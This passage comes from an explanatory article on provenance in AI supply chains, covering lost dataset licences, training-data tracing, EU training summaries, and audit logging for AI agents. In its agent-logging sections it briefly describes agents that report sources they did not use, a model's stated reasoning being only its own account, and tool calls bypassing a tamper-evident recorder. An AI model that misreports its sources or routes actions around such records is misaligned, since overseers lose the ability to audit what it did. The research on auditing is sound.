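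| A start-up fine-tunes a language model on the collection, which means training an existing model further | The collection's name, on the model's page | The names of the 201 datasets. The start-up labels its model "Apache-2.0" |
| A developer builds the model into a paid app | The model's name, in the code | The collection's name |

MIT and Apache-2.0 are *permissive* licences. They allow commercial use and mainly ask people to keep the licence text and copyright notices.

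Dina's licence file is lost at the first handoff. The "MIT" label at the second is false, which does more damage than a blank field would because the start-up has no reason to look further. Even an honest volunteer with plenty of time would struggle to fill in a single licence field for 201 datasets with different terms.

Licence restrictions are lost in real chains of datasets, models and applications. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) found 89 models trained on wukong100m, a dataset whose licence forbids commercial use and adaptations. None of the models kept the restriction. They also found an application, ai-gradio, that uses a model licensed only for non-commercial purposes. The application declares no licence, so a developer who wants to use it commercially gets no warning of the model's restriction.

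A lost licence doesn't always mean that somebody broke the law. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal court held that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement received approval in July 2026. How a company obtained its data can therefore matter even when the training was lawful. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, had circulated under an MIT licence label, which gave developers a false record of how the books were obtained.

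### The 2023 audit

To measure how often this happened, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and legal experts, traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections that developers used for fine-tuning. The group published the work as *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), and then in a journal as *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

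For each dataset, annotators collected the licence information listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to their data. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's authors had given to the data itself, since a licence in the same folder may cover only the code. If they found several, they used the strictest.

GitHub listed no licence for 72% of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70% and Hugging Face for 69%. After the annotators searched, only 31% still had no known licence. So most of the missing licences existed, but the hosting sites didn't show them.

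The audit also reports that the labels were too permissive for 29% of the datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These figures need some unpacking, because they include restricted datasets with a blank label. The audit's table shows what Hugging Face displayed for the 352 datasets that, like Dina's, were for non-commercial use only:

| Label on Hugging Face | Datasets | Share |
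|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 113 | 32% |
| No licence given | 152 | 43% |
| Non-commercial use only | 80 | 23% |
| Academic use only | 7 | 2% |

The 27% includes both of the top two rows as too permissive, but they lead to different mistakes. A cautious developer may avoid a dataset with no licence and lose data she could have used for research, but she would use a dataset from the top row in a product. Mahari and colleagues attribute many of the wrong labels to contributors who mistook the licence on the code for a licence on the data, as the volunteer did with Dina's collection.

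Some of the 352 are open to dispute. OpenAI's terms of use made up 12.3% of all the licences in the audit. The annotators counted them as a non-commercial licence because the terms forbid using ChatGPT's output to build competing models. But the terms are a contract and may not bind someone who got the data from a third party.

To fix this, the group proposed the Data Provenance Card, a file that lists each dataset's sources, creators and licences in a fixed format. Anyone who merges two collections can also merge their cards. A card would have carried Dina's name and terms into the collection if the university team had made one and the volunteer had uploaded it.

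### Licences in models and applications

The audit covered only datasets. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, also covered models and applications. They collected details of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, then searched GitHub for Python programs that used any of about 9,000 popular models. Because a model's name may appear only in a comment, they parsed each program and counted only those with code that loads the model, which left 136,375 projects.

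Only 20.7% of the links from a non-commercial dataset led to a model with the same kind of licence. At the next handoff, from model to application, the share was 6.7%. The researchers found that the licences at the two ends of a link were incompatible in 17.5% of the links from datasets to models and in 35.5% of those from models to applications.

The second figure, 35.5%, depends heavily on how one reads licences written specially for AI models, which are involved in about 85% of those conflicts. These licences may ban uses such as surveillance and often require applications to include the original terms. Without these cases, the conflict rate drops to about 5%. Under the compatibility rules in the European Commission's licensing tool, which weren't designed for AI licences, it is 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably object that the older rules miss real obligations. But an application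 that only downloads a model when it runs may not be redistributing it, so the 35.5% figure measures mismatched labels under one strict reading and probably overstates the number of breaches a court would find.

The group's prototype, LicenseRec, could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. But relicensing the app can't help in a case like Dina's. If her terms bind the start-up's model, no licence on the app will make selling it lawful, and the developer has to find another model.

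*Don't Trust the Label* (July 2026) traced 232,270 complete chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. In the other 87,639 chains, permissive terms reached the application 95.1% of the time, while terms in every stricter category did so less than 7% of the time. For example, "share-alike" licences, which require adaptations to keep the same terms, survived in 739 of 15,678 chains.

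In the 2025 study, about nine in ten of the licences found in GitHub projects were permissive, so an application will usually match a permissive dataset even if its developer never looked at the dataset's terms. The 95.1% therefore doesn't show that developers took care with permissive licences. The percentages are also shares of chains, and one popular model can appear in thousands of them.

The losses are concentrated in a few datasets. Just 10% of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the links from a dataset without a licence to a model with one. ImageNet-1K, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, reached 1,709 applications. Better records for a few dozen such datasets would help many developers, although people who gathered pictures from the web may not hold the rights needed to license them.

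Permissive licences also have conditions that datasets and models seldom meet, normally that each copy include the licence text and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found both in only 2.3% of permissively labelled datasets and 3.2% of models, compared with 74.2% of applications. GitHub users usually add a licence file to each project, whereas Hugging Face users mostly fill in a label.

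The researchers then checked whether the next party had kept the notice from the few datasets and models that had both. The notice remained in 16 of 58 links from datasets to models and 121 of 2,104 links from models to applications. Their software searched for the original wording, so it would have missed a rephrased credit.

All of these chains start from models whose makers listed their training data. In August 2025, makers had done this for 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face. The rest have a capture gap at the first link, so nobody can tell whether their makers treated licences better or worse.

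### Why training ends ordinary lineage

The start-up could have used yProv4ML, the library by Padovani and colleagues that writes PROV records during training, to list the collection as an input and the model as an output. It could even have given each of Dina's questions its own line. But even a perfect record would show only that her data went in, not which part of the model came from her.

The reason lies in how training works. A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine its output, often billions of them. Training adjusts them in small steps, each based on a batch of examples:

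```
new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient of the batch
```

An example's *gradient* contains one number for every weight, showing how a small change in that weight would change the model's error on the example. Training uses these numbers to adjust the weights, so a single question from Dina can move every weight a little. The software calculates the next batch's gradients from the new weights, so her question also alters the effect of every later example. After training, each weight is a single number, and nothing in it separates her contribution from anyone else's.

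A database query is easier to trace than training because most rows play no part in a given result. In training, every example can influence every weight. For a model with 32 billion weights and 3.2 billion training documents, a complete list of links between documents and weights would have about 10²⁰ entries. Nobody could learn much from it because it would link every document to every weight.

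People who ask where a model's answer came from usually want to know which training examples mattered. That depends on how the answer would change if the model were trained without each example. Suppose a toy model has one weight, which training sets to the average of the values 2, 4 and 9. The model predicts 5. Without the 9 it would predict 3, and without the 4 it would predict 5.5. Both values were in the training data, but removing the 9 changes the prediction four times as much as removing the 4.

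The direct way to test how a training example affects a large model is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for every document would take far too much compute. *Influence functions* estimate the effect from gradients, without retraining. They work on a small scale, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, considered them too compute-intensive for models trained on trillions of tokens.

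Removing one example at a time can also mislead. If Dina's dataset and a government website contain the same advice, removing either one may leave the model's answer unchanged. Each would then seem irrelevant, even though removing both would change the answer.

### Searching backwards from an answer

OLMoTrace avoids the question of influence and looks for copied text. It works with OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. For the largest of the models it supports, the system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. When a user asks where an answer came from, the software goes through five steps:

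1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or break off in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones. To score a stretch, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data, so long stretches with rare words get the lowest scores. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer.
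3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and also excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the question and answer as a whole.

The system uses an index prepared in advance, because reading trillions of tokens for each answer would take far too long. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it, like entries in a dictionary. To look up a phrase, the software goes to the place where it would belong in that order. If the whole phrase isn't there, the longest match for its beginning is in one of the entries on either side, so each starting point in the answer needs only one lookup. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matching stretches and retrieving the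 documents took about 4.5 seconds.

In one of the paper's examples, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and the user could open a matching document, see which web page it came from and judge whether to believe it. In another, the model solved a competition maths problem. One line of its working, a calculation of the 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appeared word for word in the data from the last stage of training.

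The match doesn't show that OLMo copied the line from that document, because the model had also trained on many other calculations and might have written the same line without it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the answer, or as evidence that the answer is true. The random choice in step 3 is another reason for caution, because a phrase may occur in thousands of documents and the user sees only ten.

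A document can also influence a model's output without sharing its wording. If OLMo gave Dina's advice in different words, the search would miss it, just as Meta's comparison of values missed "Catholic" and "Christian" once a count of 2 had replaced them. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that just renaming the variables in a program breaks a long match into short fragments, which many other programs also contain. After this renaming, OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first for passages of more than 15 tokens.

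A long, distinctive match is still good evidence that the text was in the training data, which might be all Dina needs to know. She could get that evidence for OLMo because its developers publish the data. The same method would work for any other model, but only that model's developer could run the search.

### What the EU requires developers to publish

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content, but not the full data, even if they release the model as open source. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with the same maximum fines as under Article 50.

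The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the level of detail, which depends on where the data came from:

| Type of data | What the summary must contain |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link if there is one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether the developer has such agreements, and for what kinds of media |
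| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites that the developer scraped | The names of the crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used it, and which services it came from |
| AI-generated data | The names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market |

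A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind, such as text or images, used in training, so at most 33 datasets of each kind can qualify. Dina's 5,000 questions wouldn't qualify alone, but the collection might. She could then follow the link, download the collection and find her own text in it. She still couldn't be sure that the model had been trained on her text, because a developer that used only part of a dataset just has to describe its general approach to choosing that part. The template also has no field for a dataset's licence.

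Ana, whose flood photograph appeared in a newspaper, would learn less. If the developer scraped the newspaper's website, the domain might be on the list, but the summary doesn't have to identify individual works. The Commission says this is because the law asks only for a summary and the exact mix of data is a trade secret. It recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list, but this is voluntary.

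The template does preserve the lineage between models well. A company that modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added, then names the original model and links to its summary if there is one. A reader can follow these links from model to model, much as PROV's wasDerivedFrom links a cropped image to the original photograph, until they reach a model with no summary. The start-up in Dina's case may not have to write a summary, since a company that fine-tunes a model doesn't automatically become the provider of a new general-purpose model.

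Developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 and found four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They scored the five documents on 242 points, such as whether a field was complete and whether a reader could act on it. The summary for Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest and Microsoft's document scored lowest. In that document, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by stating that it follows the laws on personal information.

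Enforcement seems to have helped. The count of public summaries had reached 39 when enforcement began, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but don't have it. Small developers that favour openness get the best grades. The French company Pleias, for example, has an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+.

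A company can get a poor grade without breaking the law, because the method also gives marks for optional details. Outsiders can't compare the summary with the data, so a good grade doesn't prove that the summary is true.

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than four million descriptions of models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face, as well as discussions and change logs, up to September 2026. Just over 1,500 records mentioned the AI Act. The descriptions mostly stated who was responsible for complying, often the next user, and seldom explained how to comply. A developer can comply without mentioning the Act, and many of these projects fall outside it, so the count doesn't measure how many break it.

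### A record for companies that trade data

The Data Provenance Standards from the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, are a voluntary set of fields that a supplier fills in for a dataset and passes on with it. The fields cover who issued the dataset, where and how the data originated, which licence applies and what uses the supplier intended. One field points to the records of the source datasets.

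Dina's data lacked that field and the one for the licence. If the university team had filled them in, the start-up could have followed the collection's record to hers and read the non-commercial terms before it trained anything. The record describes a dataset as a whole, so it wouldn't help to trace a single question. The app's developer would see it only if the start-up published it with the model. The standards are meant mainly for companies that supply data to each other, so Dina could use such a record to trace her work only if one of those companies showed it to her.

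## Recording what AI agents do

Dina's dataset still exists after the start-up has trained a model on it, so she can compare a copy with whatever record survives. An AI agent's actions leave less to check. After an agent searches a database and sends an email, the best evidence of how it did so is usually its *trace*, the log of its model calls, tool calls and results. A tool here is any program the agent can call.

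In an invented example, Emma, who handles claims at an insurance company, asks an agent called Planner to tell a customer, Jan Novak, which documents his flood claim still needs. Planner searches the claims database by surname and gets two claims, Jan's and one from a stranger, Petra Novak. It searches again by claim number and gets only Jan's. Then it passes the first result, with both claims, to a second agent, Writer, which drafts an email and sends it. The next day Jan complains that the email lists Petra's losses as well as his own.

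### Extending PROV to AI agents

PROV already allows running software to be an agent. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, add classes for what an AI agent does and the data it works with:

| Class in PROV-AGENT | Type in PROV | Examples from Emma's run |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Agent | Planner and Writer |
| Tool execution | Activity | One search of the claims database |
| Model invocation | Activity | One call to a language model |
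| Data object | Entity | A prompt, a model's response, a search result |

Each model invocation also links to an entry with the model's name, provider and settings. The relations come from PROV. Two that the flood photograph's record didn't need are wasInformedBy, which links a tool execution to a model invocation it depended on, and wasAttributedTo, which links data to the agent responsible for it. Souza and colleagues don't discuss delegation, but PROV has a relation for it, actedOnBehalfOf, which any extension can use.

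Leaving out times and model settings, the record of Emma's run could look like this:

```
used(model_call_1, request)
wasGeneratedBy(search_plan, model_call_1)
wasAttributedTo(search_plan, Planner)

wasInformedBy(search_1, model_call_1)
used(search_1, query_by_surname)
wasGeneratedBy(result_1, search_1)
wasAssociatedWith(search_1, Planner)

wasInformedBy(search_2, model_call_1)
used(search_2, query_by_claim_number)
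wasGeneratedBy(result_2, search_2)
wasAssociatedWith(search_2, Planner)

used(handing_over, result_1)
wasGeneratedBy(instructions, handing_over)
wasAssociatedWith(handing_over, Planner)
actedOnBehalfOf(Writer, Planner)

used(model_call_2, instructions)
wasGeneratedBy(draft, model_call_2)
wasAttributedTo(draft, Writer)

wasInformedBy(send_email, model_call_2)
used(send_email, draft)
wasGeneratedBy(receipt, send_email)
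wasAssociatedWith(send_email, Writer)
```

A reader can find out how Petra's losses got into the email by tracing back from send_email through the draft and the instructions to result_1, which contains both claims, and then to the search by surname. No path leads from the email to result_2, so Planner had the right data but didn't pass it on.

To capture such a record, a developer adds a short marker to each tool's code and a wrapper around each model. The marker saves the tool's inputs and outputs whenever it runs, and the wrapper saves the prompt, the response and the model's settings. A tool without a marker leaves a capture gap. This first version also stores only an agent's identifier and name, so if the insurer reconfigured Writer between two runs, Writer's entry would look the same in both.

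Souza and colleagues developed PROV-AGENT for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several settings, and an agent asks GPT-4o to choose among them. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad answer can affect thousands of later layers. Using PROV-AGENT's record, the researchers could trace a surprising choice back to its prompt and sensor data, and forward to the layers it influenced. The live link between the sensors and the simulation wasn't finished, so they ran these queries on a workflow that imitates the printing process. They published no figures for speed or storage.

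### What a plain log leaves out

Many systems would keep something closer to this:

```
09:14:02  planner  search_claims  ok
09:14:05  planner  search_claims  ok
09:14:31  writer   send_email     ok
```

Every line is true. But the run also had a detour. Writer's first draft contained Jan's bank details, so a policy check blocked it. Writer removed them and tried again, and Emma approved the second draft after a quick look. PROV could represent all of this with a second draft, a blocked attempt and an approval associated with Emma. The three-line log leaves out at least five things:

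| Missing from the log | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Arguments and results | The search by surname returned two customers' claims |
| Retries | The policy check blocked the first draft |
| Approvals | Emma approved the second draft |
| Who delegated | Planner gave Writer the task and the data |
| Which earlier result a step relied on | The email relied on the first search, not the second |

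The last of these is missing even from many detailed logs. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, point out that steps next to each other in a log may be unrelated, while a step may rely on a result from much earlier. Their prototype rebuilds the links afterwards, without any changes to the agent:

1. It collects identifiers such as file names, web addresses and storage numbers from each tool's output. If one of them appears in the arguments of a later call, the software links the two.
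2. It looks for weaker signs, such as a shared search term or column name, and stores these as candidate links.
3. A language model reviews the draft and proposes changes. The software rejects any change that refers to a step that doesn't exist or makes a step depend on a later one.

The three types of link stay distinguishable, so a reader can tell an exact match from a model's judgment. In one physics task, the rebuilt graph showed several constants feeding into a single calculation, whose result fed into two more. This structure was not apparent from the log.

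AgentTrails needs the arguments and results, so it could do little with the three-line log. Even with a full log of Emma's run, an exact match on Jan's claim number would link the email to both search results, because the number appears in each. Only Petra's claim number would link it to the first search alone. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct links by hand in ten traces, which will let them measure such errors, but they haven't published an accuracy figure yet.

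### How a link came to exist

The record of Emma's run has no wasDerivedFrom lines. Software that logs a run can capture what a step received, but not whether the step made use of it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, propose that every link in an agent's record should state how it came to exist:

| Origin | Where the link comes from | Example |
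|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | The software running the agent recorded it | The first search produced result_1 |
| Inferred | A person or a model judged it afterwards | Without result_1, the email would not have mentioned Petra |
| Declared | The agent reported it | Writer notes that its draft is based on Jan's claim |
| Derived | Software calculated it from other links | A possible path from result_1 to the email |

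Declared links are the weakest because a writer agent may cite a claim it didn't use or use one it doesn't mention. Wang and colleagues are equally cautious about a model's written reasoning, because it is more output from the model, not an observation of how the model reached its answer. One of PROV-AGENT's sample queries retrieves the model's response to find the "reasoning behind the decision". This is useful for debugging, but under the survey's definitions the response is only the model's own account.

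Claims about responsibility are always inferred. The log can show that Writer produced the draft, but not that a different agent would have left Petra out. To test that, the insurer would have to rerun the task with one thing changed, probably several times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A single accuracy score for a whole record therefore means little if it combines recorded links with judgements. Wang and colleagues also found no benchmark that tests the complete chain from an agent's sources to its final action.

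### What an auditor needs

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, approach the problem from the auditor's side. They list five conditions a record must meet before anyone can decide what an agent did, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible:

| Condition | Question for the auditor | Problem in Emma's run |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lacks the search terms and results |
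| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It lacks the blocked draft and the retry |
| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the run followed the rules? | It has no approval field |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It doesn't link Writer to Planner or Emma |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Anyone with access to the log can edit it |

They also prove a simple proposition about the third condition. If a field needed to check a rule is missing from every step that could help to decide the rule, the result is ⊥ (undecidable) rather than "complied" or "violated". Suppose the insurer's rule is that a person must approve any email containing claim data. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can check the rule from it, however many entries it has. Nian and colleagues admit that this "is not a deep result", but it means that someone has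 to decide which rules matter before the run, because a field that the software didn't save can't be added to the record later.

An empty approval field may mean that nobody approved the email or that the approval tool failed to report. Nian and colleagues suggest that software may have to mark the start and end of each phase to distinguish the two, but they leave this as an open problem.

To show that fuller recording is practical, they use Aegis, their program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis scans the arguments, checks them against the company's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It saves the arguments, the decision and the output. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so users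 would hardly notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

Aegis would have kept Emma's approval and the blocked draft. It would also have shown that Writer sent the email, but it might not have shown that Planner had delegated the task. Aegis captures the immediate caller and session, but not the full delegation chain.

### Recovering a record from the text alone

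Sometimes only the agent's output is left, for example after someone pastes it into a report. Nian and colleagues tested a method for these cases called implicit execution tracing. It works much like Claude's text watermark, except that each agent has its own key. An auditor with all the keys moves a window along the text, scores each part against every key, and looks for places where the best-matching key changes, which are probably where one agent stopped writing and another began.

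The tests used groups of four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. The stretches of text it attributed to each agent had an 81–84% overlap with the true stretches (the text in both divided by the text in either). The order it recovered for the stretches scored 0.91–0.95 for similarity to the true order.

The researchers also damaged the evidence by removing agents' names, shuffling the boundaries between turns, or replacing sensitive details with placeholders. With every name removed, the method scored only 21.5–24.5% at identifying agents, while the comparison methods scored 0–4.2%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time. Because the comparison methods scored below that, the scoring is probably stricter than a simple count of correct guesses, but the method's score is still too low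 to justify blaming a particular agent.

Even a perfect result would show only who wrote which words. It could identify Writer as the email's author but not recover the database searches or Emma's approval. The insurer would also have had to set up the keys before the run.

Nian and colleagues developed all the tools that produced their evidence, and they haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a working system. They also report 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects. Security flaws are only indirect evidence about record-keeping, so we can't tell from these findings how many agents could pass an audit.

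### Carrying one identifier between services

Planner, the claims database and Writer may run on different machines and keep separate logs. To join the logs, the services need a shared name for the run, which was the hardest part of the Provenance Challenges. OpenTelemetry, the software-monitoring standard, names each run with a *trace ID*. Each operation within the run, such as a database search, is a *span* with its own ID.

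The identifiers travel between services in a short piece of text called traceparent, defined by the World Wide Web Consortium. It could look like this:

```
00-3f9c1e7a5b2d48060c9e7f1a2b3d4e5f-a1b2c3d4e5f60718-01
```

The first part is the format's version, the second is the trace ID, and the third identifies the span that is making the call. The last part can show that the caller may have recorded this trace, since many operators keep only a sample. In Emma's run, the process would go like this:

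1. Planner's software creates a trace ID when Emma's request arrives.
2. When Planner searches the database, its software sends traceparent along with the query.
3. The database service records the search as a new span with the same trace ID, and names Planner's span as its parent.
4. Planner's software sends the trace ID to Writer's service with the instructions, and Writer's service sends it on to the email service.
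5. Anyone with access to all the logs can search for the trace ID and arrange the spans as a tree.

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in late 2024. MCP requests have a field for extra information, _meta, and an accepted proposal reserves three names in it: traceparent, tracestate and baggage. The last two carry further details about the trace. MCP normally requires a prefix on such names, but these three are exempt because existing software already looked for the plain names. If a developer wrote "io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent" instead, the next service wouldn't find it and the trace would break. The designers of Agent Client Protocol have proposed reserving the same three names.

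Support for this varies. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the documentation for MCP's official Ruby library, the library passes the three values through unchanged but leaves developers to connect them to their monitoring software. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, had to patch private code in the first version of MCP's Python package to read the values on a server. The package's second version handles them without patches. According to New Relic, a revision of MCP dated 28 July 2026 removed sessions, so developers can no longer use them to group an agent's calls.

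A trace ID connects operations, but it doesn't show which data each one relied on. Both searches in Emma's run would have Planner's span as their parent, and the tree alone wouldn't show which result reached Writer. A trace ID also helps only if the auditor can get the other logs. If Writer belonged to an outside company, the insurer would have the ID but no right to see the matching entries. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls reach.

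### A vocabulary still in development

Once the logs are together, their fields need to mean the same thing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets names for operations such as creating an agent, and related documents cover model calls and MCP. The names have changed often. Greptime (2026) lists the revisions, including one that replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". Software that searches for only one of these names will miss logs that use the other, but a simple translation table can fix this.

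OpenTelemetry moved its GenAI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, it still classed them as in development and had published no official release there, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). Companies are using them anyway. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its Claude Platform in October as a public beta.

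OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that even with shared conventions, connecting each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time. It describes an experiment in which AI agents do much of that work for engineers to review. Holloran (2026) warns in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that token counts from different model providers mean different things even when they share a name, so adding them up can give a false total.

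### Which agent was it?

A trace ID identifies a run, not an agent. The name "Writer" doesn't reliably identify the agent either, because another company may have an agent with the same name. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things people may mean by an agent's identity: the trained model, the agent as someone configured it, the particular copy running on a machine, and the authority it has from a person or organisation. The insurer might need all four. For example, if Writer made the mistake because its instructions had changed, the insurer couldn't tell that from the model's name.

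Many companies can't tell their agents apart even in their own logs. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. Others let agents use an employee's credentials. If Writer logs in as Emma, the email system will record Emma as the sender, much as Horizon attributed some of Fujitsu's entries to the subpostmaster who was logged on.

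One fix is to derive the identifier from a cryptographic key. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026), each agent has a private key, and its identifier is the hash of the matching public key. The agent signs its requests with the private key, and a certificate links the identifier to the company that runs the agent.

This makes it hard to use another agent's name, but the identifier stays the same if someone swaps the model or edits its instructions, so Nguyen and Husain check those separately. Their log also doesn't yet record who delegated a task to whom. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use for verifying a chain of several delegations, so an auditor may be able to prove that Writer made a request but not that Emma authorised it.

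### Hash-chained and signed logs

After Jan's complaint, someone at the insurer might want to change the log, perhaps to add an approval that never happened. A hash chain makes such changes detectable because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 2, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 3. Updating that copy changes entry 3's hash too, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry.

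*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses this method. Each entry has fields for the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what actually ran, its effects, the sources used, the versions of the code, and who delegated the task. These fields would fill all five gaps in Emma's log. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because it may be private and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

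The separate fields also make the log easier to search. In a simulated incident with one relevant policy check, a text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, while a search of the right field returned only the correct entry.

The researchers then tampered with a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the final entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Grouping the entries into batches of 100 and saving a combined hash for each batch revealed those two changes as well.

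A more basic weakness of a chain is that whoever controls the whole log can rewrite it from the beginning. Signing the entries stops an outsider who lacks the key, but the insurer has its own key and could even keep two valid versions, showing one to Jan's lawyer and the other to a regulator. Neither version would contain an error, so the recorder detected this kind of fraud only by comparing the log with a hash that had already left the insurer's control.

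Bindschaedler and colleagues publish each batch's hash on a blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. A time-stamping service may be simpler if both sides have agreed on one in advance. In either case, the company can still rewrite anything recorded since the last published hash. With batches of 100 events and one event per second, that is up to 100 seconds of activity.

None of this guarantees that the log is complete. If Writer had sent the email through a program that bypassed the recorder, the chain would have no entry for it and would still pass every check. Fujitsu's checksums had the same limitation, since they protected only what reached the audit file. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they don't aim for completeness. They suggest that special hardware could prove that all tool calls went through unmodified recording software, but they haven't built this, and it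 wouldn't cover routes outside the protected system.

An attacker who takes over the machine can also write new false entries with valid hashes and signatures. Intruders who bring their own agents have no reason to use the victim's recorder, so investigators have to reconstruct what the agents did from the evidence that remains, as they did after the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

### Storage and privacy

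The integrity checks take little time or storage. Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per event and stored 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. At 512 bytes each, a million events take up about half a gigabyte.

Prompts can take far more space, because an agent usually sends the whole conversation to the model again with each call. Suppose a run has 100 model calls and the conversation grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, or about 400 kilobytes. The average prompt is about 200 kilobytes, so saving every prompt in full takes about 20 megabytes. If the software instead saves each message once and refers to it by its hash afterwards, it needs only about 400 kilobytes plus a list of references. The reader then needs both the list and the stored messages to reconstruct a prompt.

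Privacy is a harder problem. A full trace of Emma's run contains Petra's losses and Jan's bank details, so the record made to investigate a leak is another copy of the leaked data. Holloran recommends keeping prompts out of traces by default, and OpenTelemetry's conventions include an agent's system instructions only if a developer opts in. These defaults are sensible for a team that mainly monitors speed and cost, but they leave an auditor with no record of what Planner told Writer.

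Nguyen and Husain compromise by storing a hash of each tool's arguments. If the insurer keeps the original query somewhere else, an auditor can use the hash to check that it is the one Planner used. If nobody kept the query, the auditor can't recover it from the hash. Hashes also hide short values poorly. Someone who suspects that a query contained only a six-digit claim number can hash all million possibilities and find the match, unless the software mixed in a secret value before hashing.

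Agent Flight Recorder instead encrypts the contents of each event with a separate key. The insurer can give an auditor the keys to three events without revealing the other 997. It can also make old contents unreadable by destroying their keys, which leaves the hashes in place and the chain valid. But the software calculates each event's key from a single batch key, so anyone who obtains that key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch. Destroying only the keys to Petra's events wouldn't keep them unreadable, because the software could calculate those keys again. The insurer would have to replace the batch key and re-encrypt the events it wants to keep. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't promise that this would satisfy European data protection law.

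## Reconstructing an intrusion by AI agents at Hugging Face

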